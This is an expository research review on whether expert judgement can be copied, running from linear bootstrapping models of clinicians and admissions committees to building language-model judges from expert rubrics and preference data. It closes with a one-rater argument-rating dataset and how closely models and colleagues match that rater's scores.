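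A copy of this kind removes the expert's noise but also loses whatever she knows beyond the recorded cues. A more consistent expert has less noise to remove, so she needs less extra knowledge to outperform the copy. With R_s at 0.95 and everything else unchanged, the value of C at which she and the copy are equally accurate falls to about 0.15.

Goldberg's psychologists fit this account. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Inconsistency lowered his accuracy by about 0.072, and the remainder of his judgement raised it by about 0.046, so the formula was more accurate by just under 0.03. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings raised R_s to 0.89, which left little noise to remove. C also rose to 0.13, and the average had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for its own formula.

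The name "consistency" for R_s is a little misleading. A judge who applied a complicated rule identically every time would have a low R_s, because no linear formula would predict her well. Goldberg also found no relationship between R_s and accuracy among the psychologists he studied, so a funder can't choose whom to copy by looking for the most predictable expert.

### Dawes's admissions committee and the random formulas

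Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's in Oregon, tried the method on a decision closer to research evaluation. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) recounts the study, which he had published in 1971. The University of Oregon's psychology department admitted graduate students based on an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and a rough rating of the applicant's college. Dawes compared the admissions committee's average rating of each student with the faculty's rating two to five years into the programme. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25, and one fitted directly to the later faculty ratings reached 0.38 on students whose data were not used to fit it.

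The committee's figure probably understates its skill, because the applicants it rejected never received faculty ratings. Dawes could only compare students within the fairly narrow range the committee admitted.

In 1971 Dawes gave much the same explanation as Goldberg, that a formula captures the valid principles a judge follows without the lapses. A year later he wrote "I was wrong". He had begun to wonder whether linear formulas beat people even when the weights don't come from an expert. He asked a research assistant to build 10,000 formulas for each of several prediction tasks. The weights were random, except that each cue counted in the right direction, so better grades always helped an applicant. He also tried giving every cue the same weight.

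| What the judges predicted | Judge | Judge's formula | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
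| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights matched or beat the judges in all five tasks, and they beat the formulas modelled on the judges in three. Equal weights beat those formulas in all five. In three tasks they also beat the formula fitted to outcomes, which Dawes attributed to having too few cases to estimate that formula's weights reliably.

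Weights matter so little because formulas with quite different weights often produce similar rankings. Dawes gives the example of four unrelated cues, two of which deserve twice the weight of the others. Someone who doubles the wrong pair still produces scores that correlate 0.80 with the correct ones. An expert who roughly knows which cues matter and in which direction will end up near the best formula, and so will almost anyone else who knows the directions. Dawes later called formulas with non-optimal weights *improper* linear models and made the general case for them in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*.

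A copy of an expert that predicts outcomes better than she does may have captured her strategy and removed the noise, or it may be doing what any sensible formula would do with the same information. This ambiguity is a problem for anyone who wants to copy one particular person. Dawes's equal-weights formula is a baseline, like the generic-expert prompt that an emulator ought to beat. Dawes thought human judges were best used to decide which variables to include, but he wasn't quite ready to give up the idea that a formula distils the essence of someone's expertise.

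### How general the effect is

Colin Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) combined the mathematics with data from earlier studies and plausible assumptions about how its terms relate. He concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". He also concluded that people can apply bootstrapping blindly when outcomes are missing or vague and still be confident of an improvement.

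The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled five decades of lens model studies, covering 259 task environments from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgements. The judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, and G R_e, the estimated accuracy of the judges' formulas, averaged 0.64. G averaged 0.81, R_e 0.79, R_s 0.80 and C 0.05. The journal version (2008) covers 249 environments.

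These averages somewhat overstate the formulas' advantage. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy from the equation, and they note that only a test on new cases can establish it. Most of the environments were laboratory tasks with novice judges. Experimenters had often built the outcomes from the cues, so judges had nothing else useful to know, and when a study of this kind didn't report C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. In the 27 environments with expert judges, C averaged 0.17 and the formula's advantage was 0.01, compared with 0.11 for novices.

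Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, criticise Camerer for including laboratory tasks. They excluded studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, which left 52 tasks from 35 studies. The formulas outperformed the judges in 42 of these tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices, which resembles Karelaia and Hogarth's pattern. They then corrected a subset of 44 tasks for measurement error and similar problems, using corrections from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, an earlier paper they wrote with a colleague. This raised the estimated gain to 0.23, with experts benefiting slightly more than novices. It therefore remains unclear whether experts have less to gain from a formula.

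Some judges did beat their formulas. Ten clinicians who estimated people's IQ from summaries of inkblot tests beat theirs by as much as 0.17, and sixteen insurance managers who predicted which salesmen would succeed beat theirs by 0.08. Judges and formulas did equally well in four weather-forecasting tasks.

### Objections to the comparison

In most of these studies, the judge and the formula both saw only a row of numbers describing each patient or applicant. A clinician who met the patient might have noticed something that no scale measures, and Dawes accepts that the studies leave out this kind of information. The researchers were therefore testing how well people combine cues that an analyst has already chosen, and formulas are very good at that. Noticing what matters in the first place, such as that a proposal will end up measuring the wrong thing, is a different skill, and probably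 a large part of research taste.

Karelaia and Hogarth found some evidence on this point in 40 environments where judges had to work out the cue values themselves, and often identify the cues too. C averaged 0.13 there, against 0.03 where the experimenter supplied the values, and the formula's advantage was half as large (0.05 against 0.10). The judges apparently used information missing from the analysts' models. Meehl's example of such information was a broken leg, which would keep a man at home when an otherwise reliable formula predicts that he will go to the cinema.

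The comparison also needs a measurable outcome. Goldberg meant his method for situations without one, but he could only test it where outcomes were available, and he assumed that the result would carry over. For research, the nearest substitute for a measured outcome is often another group's opinion. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of 0.08 in 33 tasks with an objective outcome, but only 0.03 in four tasks where the outcome was itself somebody's judgement. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but research evaluation would mostly be this second kind of task.

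A formula also doesn't correct a judge's mistaken beliefs. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about how much a piece of information is worth, the formula will weight it wrongly too. Such a misconception lowers G in the equation, and bootstrapping leaves G unchanged. A funder whose experts all overrate famous universities would get a formula that consistently overrates them.

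### From formulas to language models

A language model reads the whole proposal, so nobody has to choose a few cues in advance. It could therefore learn some of the expert's knowledge that a formula misses, for example that she distrusts a certain kind of control group, or that she accepts a small sample only when the effect should be large.

An ideal emulator would predict the expert's verdicts as well as the text allows. It would miss only noise and whatever she knew from outside the text, such as a conversation with the applicant or an unpublished failure at another laboratory. If she had no outside knowledge, C would be zero in the matching version of the equation, and the emulator would be at least as accurate as she is on proposals like those it learned from. Real emulators fall short of this ideal by an unknown amount, and we can't estimate it from the old studies. The closest test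 of this is a study in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from real biopsy slides. The formulas were about as accurate as the pathologists they modelled, trailing by 0.01, but they still used nine recorded cues.

A language model is also worse than a formula at removing noise. A formula with 11 weights can memorise little of a psychologist's inconsistency when it is fitted to hundreds of ratings, but it memorises more when there are few. In the hospital sample where Goldberg's psychologists were most accurate, all 29 formulas beat their judges when he fitted them to all 200 profiles, but only 62% did when he fitted them to 33 profiles and tested them on the rest. A language model has billions of weights, and an expert may supply only a hundred verdicts. Its earlier training helps a lot, but fine-tuning can still teach it the expert's inconsistencies, so a developer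 has to test it on verdicts it has never seen and stop training before that happens.

A formula's whole advantage over the judge is that it gives the same score to the same case every time. A language model may change its verdict when someone rewords the question or swaps the order of two proposals. Averaging its answers over several wordings removes part of this variation, as averaging the judgements of the 29 psychologists did.

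In at least one result similar to Goldberg's, a fine-tuned language model beat a panel of editors. That model learned from a field's record, so the result doesn't show whether a model of one editor would beat that editor. Testing this would require one expert's verdicts, later outcomes for the same proposals, and a generic emulator for comparison. Without the generic emulator, a win might not show that the model had learned anything specific to the expert, since Dawes's random formulas also beat judges.

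## What experts can and cannot put into words

Goldberg's formulas learned from the psychologists' ratings, so nobody had to ask the psychologists how they reached them. People who build a judge out of a language model usually begin by asking. They interview the expert, write down her criteria and put the criteria in a prompt. Tacit knowledge is the obvious obstacle to this, and it also underlies a broader argument that nobody can copy expert judgement at all:

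1. Expert judgement of research rests on tacit knowledge, which experts use but cannot fully state.
2. What people cannot state, they cannot pass on by instruction.
3. So nobody can copy expert judgement into a machine.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that instruction is the only way to get judgement into a machine. This was roughly true of most *expert systems* in the early 1980s, which reasoned from rules their builders had written by hand, but it isn't true of a model that learns from examples. The two premises are still worth testing, because they affect whether a developer should spend an expert's time on interviews or on verdicts.

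### How well experts know their own reasons

Experts' accounts of their own thinking are often wrong. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, studied researchers with different levels of expertise as they designed a simulated experiment and analysed its data. Their explanations of how they solved the problems were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more common where the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the situation. Research taste probably depends on a lot of this kind of thinking.

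Doctors have a similar difficulty. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports two studies of British family doctors. In one, 32 doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated themselves than one the researchers had inferred statistically from their decisions. In the other, the information that 30 doctors chose to look at matched what they said influenced their decisions, but not what actually did. The doctors may have known what they paid attention to and assumed that it influenced them. Similarly, a reviewer who reads every methods section closely could sincerely report that methods decide her scores when the scores depend mostly on how important the question is.

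These studies compare two reconstructions of a judge's policy, one inferred statistically from the judge's decisions and one described by the judge, as Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*. Neither shows directly what is in the expert's head, and if the two disagree, the statistical one could be wrong. Even so, the evidence mostly supports the premise that expert judgement is partly tacit.

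### When an outsider can find the words

Chick sexing is a common example of a skill that experts cannot explain. Professionals can separate male from female chicks for egg producers soon after hatching, at about 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that many claim to have no idea how they decide, and that they look at the chick's rear end and "see" the answer.

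Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to put the skill into words. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in 18 published pictures. When they compared the circled regions, they noticed that a bump the size of a pinhead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

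They then showed the pictures to 36 students and academics with no experience of the task. Half of them spent about a minute reading instructions on where to look and what shape to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while the other half's fell slightly. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures, but the pictures showed rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to handling a live bird. After reading the instructions, the novices also found more of the same pictures hard as the professionals did, and the correlation between the two groups' scores across pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

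An expert who says she can't explain her judgement may therefore be able to do so with the right interviewer. In Collins's classification, the shape of the bump was relational tacit knowledge, which people could describe if somebody made the effort. Scholars disagree about how much knowledge is of this kind. The management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka claimed that tacit knowledge could be converted into explicit knowledge, but *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge* criticises this as a serious misrepresentation of Polanyi. Chick sexing is also an unusually easy case for an interviewer, because the judgement depends mostly on one visible feature and cutting open the bird settles any disagreement. A research proposal has no such feature and no comparable way to settle disagreements.

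### Learning from cases instead

The chick sexers had learned their skill without the instruction sheet. None of those whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed remembered seeing simple diagrams in training. They sorted live birds while experts checked the results, and after two or three months they were right about 95% of the time. Collins's laser builders learned in much the same way. Apprentices acquire judgement from cases and corrections, so the skill can be passed on even if the premise about instruction is true. This is the main reply to the argument against copying. A model trained on an expert's verdicts also learns from cases, but it has less to learn from than an apprentice, since it is usually given only the proposal and the score and cannot watch her read.

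In an early comparison of rules stated by experts with rules learned from their decisions, Michalski, Davis and colleagues built a program in the early 1980s that diagnosed 17 soybean diseases from facts a grower could easily observe (*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*). Plant pathologists supplied one set of rules by describing how they made a diagnosis, including which symptoms were important and which merely confirmed a suspicion. A learning program produced the other set from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. On 340 cases, the program's first choice was correct 71.8% of the time with the stated rules and 97.6% with the learned ones. The stated rules included the right disease among their suggestions in 96.9% of cases. The pathologists had apparently named the right symptoms, but their rules were worse at choosing between diseases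 that look alike.

The size of that gap is uncertain. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) reports that two of the stated rules had rainfall conditions that conflicted with recorded cases. One required unusually dry weather for a disease that nearly always appeared in normal or wet weather. Some of the stated rules' errors may therefore have been mistakes in writing them down. Edwards also could not reproduce the published results by hand, but she was using a public copy of the data that differed from the original.

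### Writing a rubric with an expert

Developers still begin with the expert's words, partly because a page of criteria takes much less work to produce than hundreds of verdicts. They usually start with an interview, which works best when it is about particular cases. If the interviewer asks the researcher in the opening case what makes a good proposal, she will probably mention novelty and rigour, as almost anyone would. If the interviewer points to the paragraph that bothered her, she might say that the applicants count how often a model admits to lying and treat a falling count as evidence of honesty.

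The developer then turns her answers into a rubric. "Mark the proposal down if its measure could improve while the thing it stands for got worse" is much closer to what she meant than "Is the method rigorous?", which gives a model very little guidance. *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers from Chrome for Developers, recommends that experts agree on such criteria before they label anything. They then mark 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail and write a reason for each verdict. The developer puts the rubric in the model's prompt, along with a few of these samples to show how the experts reason.

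The next step is to find disagreements and revise the rubric. The guide measures agreement between two experts with *Cohen's kappa*, which removes the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two experts agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each says "pass". If each passes half the samples and they agree on 80%, then p_e is 0.5 and κ is 0.6. If each passes 90%, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so agreeing on 80% is slightly worse than chance. The guide tells developers to keep rewriting the rubric until κ reaches 0.61. They then run the model on the same samples, read its explanations wherever it disagrees with the experts, and revise the rubric again. The last check uses 15 to 20 new samples.

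This procedure suits a company that wants a consistent standard, but it has to change when the target is one person. The guide recommends three experts and a majority vote, which would remove any judgement peculiar to one of them. For a single expert, it suggests having her relabel a random 10% of the samples a week later, which is five samples at most. The final check also uses few samples. If an emulator matches her on 16 of 20 new samples, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

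A model may also fail to follow a good rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the conversation unchanged. The verdict should also have reversed, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases when the answer came from a Gemma model and 32.2% when it came from a Llama model. A different judge might follow the rubric more closely, and a developer can easily run this test before trusting one.

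Some criteria also lose less than others when they are written down. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared research plans on each of 100 samples. Language models agreed with the experts' majority 78–84% of the time on whether a plan addressed its requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on whether it was clear how to carry it out.

### Criteria that change during grading

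The rubric procedure assumes that an expert has settled her criteria before she starts grading, but often she hasn't. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine industry practitioners a tool for building automatic checks on a model's output and asked them to check lists of names that a model had extracted from 100 tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the lists, but they worked out those criteria by grading. The researchers used the term *criteria drift* for how their criteria changed as a result.

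Some practitioners added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not imagined. Others kept a criterion but changed what it meant. Two of them at first failed any list that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they wanted to pass those that were mostly proper nouns. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice gave a bad grade to output they did not think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

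People could also use the same words for different criteria. All nine had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the model to leave out anything that appeared as a hashtag, so "#Nike" would produce no entry. Another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users changed their criteria after reading a model's outputs, and they became more inclined to add points about formatting and readability. Some earlier themes became less common, possibly because the concrete examples narrowed people's attention. The researchers asked whether the criteria had really drifted or people were reacting to the particular outputs they had seen. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026),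 a study of developers working with experts, describes a more useful change. When the experts saw a model's ratings next to the outputs, they noticed where they disagreed with it and made their criteria more descriptive.

If an expert's criteria drift as she grades research, her first 20 verdicts and her last 20 may follow different rules, and an emulator trained on both learns a mixture. She can regrade the early cases once her criteria have settled. The developer can also give her a second batch from a different source, to see whether she still applies the new criteria or whether they were only a response to the first batch.

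### Extracting principles from recorded preferences

A developer can also start from the verdicts and work back to the words. In *constitutional AI*, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge outputs during training. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this by looking for the short list of principles that best lets a model reproduce a set of recorded choices. Their method has five steps:

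1. A language model reads each pair of texts with the recorded choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to the recorded pairs, and the program counts how often the principle picks the text that the person chose.
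5. The program discards principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and keeps the best few.

The researchers tested whether a list of principles can override a model's default preferences. They took people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers and reversed every one. With no principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices on unseen pairs. With principles extracted from 65 pairs, it matched 66%. On the original choices, which GPT-4o already predicted well, principles gave no improvement. An expert with unusual views should therefore benefit most from this method.

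They also made "personal constitutions" of three principles each for two users. Each list improved the model's predictions for its own user but did not transfer well to the other. But the users had supplied only 9 and 12 choices, and the researchers tested the lists on the same choices they had used to create them.

The method can find rules that a judge would never state. On two large datasets, the principle of choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched people's choices about 57% of the time when it applied. People may not have chosen those answers for their length, though, and Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with the choices. Different lists of principles may explain the same data equally well. An extracted principle is therefore best checked with the expert, who may not have realised, for example, that she marks down proposals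 with more than four aims.

The list also leaves out how to use the principles when they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave the same extracted principles to a language model and to a simple majority vote, in which each applicable principle cast one vote. The two agreed on only 73% of choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model was more accurate (64.5% against 60.7%), probably because it filled the gaps with its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy came from those preferences and not from the principles.

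An improved method called ICAI+ drops weak principles early and rewrites middling ones using cases where they succeed and fail. It raised agreement between the model and the vote to 78% and brought their accuracy within a point of each other. But different models still interpreted the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they picked the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for one model asked twice. A written copy of an expert's taste would therefore need retesting whenever its owner switched to a new model. All of these figures come from preferences about chatbot answers and may not carry over to judgements of research.

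### Nine experts and their stated criteria

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether stated criteria help a model copy a particular expert. Nine experts, three in language technology and six in the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. Each proposal had up to six scores, for technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need, market size and competitive advantage. Scoring these proposals is closer to reviewing grants than chick sexing is, though it is still not judging research.

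The experts also filled in a questionnaire about their background, how they assign scores on each dimension, and why they would give particular scores to some example proposals. The researchers then tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, give each expert's scores. They compared four methods:

- asking the model with no examples (*zero-shot*);
- putting a few of the expert's scored proposals in the prompt;
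- fine-tuning on the expert's small training set;
- *model editing*, which calculates a targeted change to some of the model's weights from a few examples, and which researchers developed mainly for correcting single facts.

They tried editing with the expert's background alone, then added her stated criteria, and then her reasons. The table below gives the percentage of exact matches on proposals outside the training set, and its last two columns give the change in percentage points from editing with background alone.

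| Expert | Zero-shot | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuned | Edited, background only | Adding criteria | Adding criteria and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
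| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 | −4.3 | −12.9 |
| Mean | 16.1 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 29.4 | −3.2 | −5.1 |

Results varied widely between experts. With no examples, the model matched expert A on a third of scores and expert C on about one in 43. No method was best for every expert. Editing did best for five, but by less than a point for three of them, and fine-tuning beat it by more than 25 points for expert D.

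Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Most of the drops were small. The percentages for those seven experts are consistent with test sets as small as 43 to 124 scores. If the sets were that small, the drop was one to three scores for six of the experts and eight scores for expert G. The direction of the changes is more informative than their size, because if criteria made no difference, at least seven of the eight changes would be drops only about once in 28 tries. The criteria didn't help overall, and they may have done some harm.

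Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' scoring depends on tacit knowledge that their criteria leave out. They also point out that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. All the published percentages for this check are multiples of one-eighth, so the sample may have been very small. If the experts' judgement shifted like this before they wrote their criteria, the criteria could differ slightly from the judgement behind the scores the model had to match.

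The researchers tested stated criteria only through model editing, a technique built for inserting facts, which may be a poor way to convey a scoring policy. They didn't put the criteria in a prompt, as almost everyone else does, and a much larger model might have made better use of them. They also had few examples from each expert, and a single edit raised average accuracy by between 2.5 and 8 points depending on which example they used.

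Part of what the model learned was probably just where each expert's scores tend to fall. Averaged over the editing runs, it matched the experts on 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing would do better than 4% on any scale with fewer than 24 points, so the model must have given scores that the experts rarely gave. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to some dimensions needing outside knowledge or value judgements. That fits innovativeness, but the model did nearly as well on market size as on technical validity, and market size also seems to need outside knowledge. A model that always gave each expert's most common score would have been a useful comparison.

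This evidence supports the premise that people can't pass on by instruction what they can't state, though a good interviewer can sometimes find words the expert never had. It doesn't support the conclusion that nobody can copy the judgement. Fine-tuning a small model on each expert's scores for a handful of proposals, without any explanations, raised the average rate of exact matches from 16% to 33%. That is still a poor copy, but a fairer test needs an expert who has judged many more proposals.

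## Learning from one expert's ratings of arguments

A fairer test than the one Lin and colleagues ran needs an expert who has judged hundreds of cases. The best available example is Emery Cooper of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who has rated more than 1,400 arguments by hand. Her ratings make up most of a dataset called *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* (LMCA). Several of her colleagues rated some of the same arguments, so researchers can compare how closely a model's ratings match Cooper's with how closely another person's do.

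The arguments concern philosophy, decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), AI safety, politics and other subjects. Rating them resembles evaluating conceptual alignment research, which people also do mainly by thinking, though it is not the same as choosing which research to fund. However, only a small minority of the early entries were about AI safety or decision theory, according to the team's announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*.

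### Why rate arguments and not conclusions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues call a question *conceptual* if nobody can realistically find out the true answer, no accepted method settles it, and people can still make progress by debating arguments. For example, whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a chemical causes cancer isn't, even if the answer is hard to get. Nobody has a list of correct answers to conceptual questions, so a developer can't train a model on them.

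The researchers get around this by rating arguments. They think people can judge arguments about a philosophical issue with less dispute than conclusions, especially when they see what each argument is responding to. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob could object that our intuitions about some cases depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible, that the one about intuitions is more central, and that the one about infinity becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice limits her theory to finite cases.

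As evidence, the researchers point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. The researchers' own ratings also gave some support, because after discussion, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true agreed closely on how strong the critique was.

Rating an argument sometimes still requires judging its conclusion. If a position depends entirely on the claim that God exists, and a critique simply denies it, the rater has to take a side. The researchers accept this, but they found that it caused much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant.

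### Seven scores for each critique

Each entry in the dataset has a *position*, which can be anything from one line to a long essay, and a *critique* that tries to refute it. The rater gives the critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

- *Centrality* is how much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness* is the share of the critique that is true.
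- *Clarity* is how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- *Dead weight* is the share of the critique that contributes nothing to its argument.
- *Single issue* is how far the critique sticks to one objection.
- *Overall* is the quality of the critique, all things considered. The rater starts from centrality multiplied by strength and adjusts for insight, precision and errors.

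Under the rubric, if a critique's centrality times its strength is 0.25, a reader who had fully accepted the position should become a quarter less confident in it. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would be enough to make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would lower that to 50%, a fall of one-third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about a third. Raters often can't agree whether a critique is central but weak or marginal but strong, so the researchers compare only the product of the two scores.

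The rubric also covers some difficult cases. A critique is no stronger for appealing to authority or for making a point that anyone holding the position would already know, such as that a policy might have unspecified downsides. If the position is ambiguous, the rater gives most weight to the plausible interpretation that makes the critique weakest.

### A critique that fooled a model

One position in the dataset offers a counterexample to the *is–ought gap*, the idea that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that only describe how things are. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like descriptions, but the conclusion is moral.

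One critique makes the plausible but mistaken objection that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone who rejected morality altogether could accept it. A better critique attacks the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. This implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. Three raters gave the better critique overall scores between 0.95 and 1. The table shows their scores for the mistaken critique beside those from Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025.

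| | Cooper | Oesterheld | Nguyen | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

All four gave the bad critique full marks for clarity and for sticking to one issue, and found no dead weight in it.

Opus 4's written reasoning came close to the right answer. Opus 4 described the first premise as "grammatically descriptive", but then concluded that it contained a hidden moral claim and called this a well-known fallacy. The critique resembles a good standard objection, and the model seems to have rated it more highly for that reason. This was one of its largest mistakes on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical failure, in which a model settles on a verdict without much thought. Putting examples in the prompt made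 models reason more carefully and prevented some of these mistakes.

### Measuring the distance from one rater

The researchers use two measures. The first, the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, depends on whether the model puts critiques in the same order as Cooper. For every two critiques of the same position, the penalty is:

- 0 if the model prefers the one she prefers;
- the gap between her two overall scores if the model prefers the other one;
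- half that gap if the model scores them equally.

The penalties are averaged within each position and then across positions, and a lower result is better. Suppose Cooper gives three critiques of one position 0.90, 0.40 and 0.30, and a model gives them 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80. The model ties the first and second, which costs half of 0.50, or 0.25. It reverses the first and third, which costs 0.60, and the second and third, which costs 0.10. The error is

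(0.25 + 0.60 + 0.10) / 3 ≈ 0.32.

Because of the weighting, the model is penalized little for reversing the second and third critiques. Cooper only slightly preferred one to the other, and that preference might be noise. A judge that ordered the critiques at random would be penalized by half of each gap on average, for an error of 0.20, so this model does worse than chance. The measure does not depend on how harsh the model is. It is somewhat noisy on this dataset, because few positions have a good spread of strong and weak critiques.

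The second measure, the *custom weighted loss*, compares the scores themselves. Half of it is the difference between the model's overall score and the rater's. The rest is 0.2 times the difference in centrality × strength, 0.1 times the difference in each of clarity and correctness, and 0.05 times the difference in each of dead weight and single issue. (If the rater finds a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and overall count.) On the bad is–ought critique, Opus 4's loss against Cooper is

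0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73,

while Oesterheld's is 0.02 and Nguyen's is 0.045.

### How closely other people match Cooper

Even careful colleagues don't reproduce Cooper's ratings exactly, and the gap gives a rough idea of how closely a model could match her. The table shows three colleagues' average custom weighted loss against her first ratings. GPT-5, the best model the researchers tested in 2025, rated the same critiques.

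| Colleague | Critiques rated by both | Colleague's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The colleagues' ratings were 22–33% closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. Each colleague was giving an independent opinion, not trying to predict hers, so a good emulator might get closer than any of them did.

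A smaller study tested how much of the gap came from Cooper herself. She and three colleagues rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions without seeing one another's scores, and two more people rated part of the set. Cooper then rechecked most of her ratings with the best AI judges' verdicts available to her. Afterward, the group discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, about nine minutes per critique, and continued in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, never just because others disagreed.

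The researchers treated the average of everyone's final ratings as an approximation of the right answer. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 away from it on average and her rechecked ratings 0.077, so rechecking cut the distance by more than a third before anyone had tried to persuade her. She felt the AI verdicts had added little beyond the second look. A rater who gave exactly the group's final average would have a loss of 0.126 against her first ratings and 0.079 against her rechecked ones. GPT-5 had a loss of 0.206 against her first ratings.

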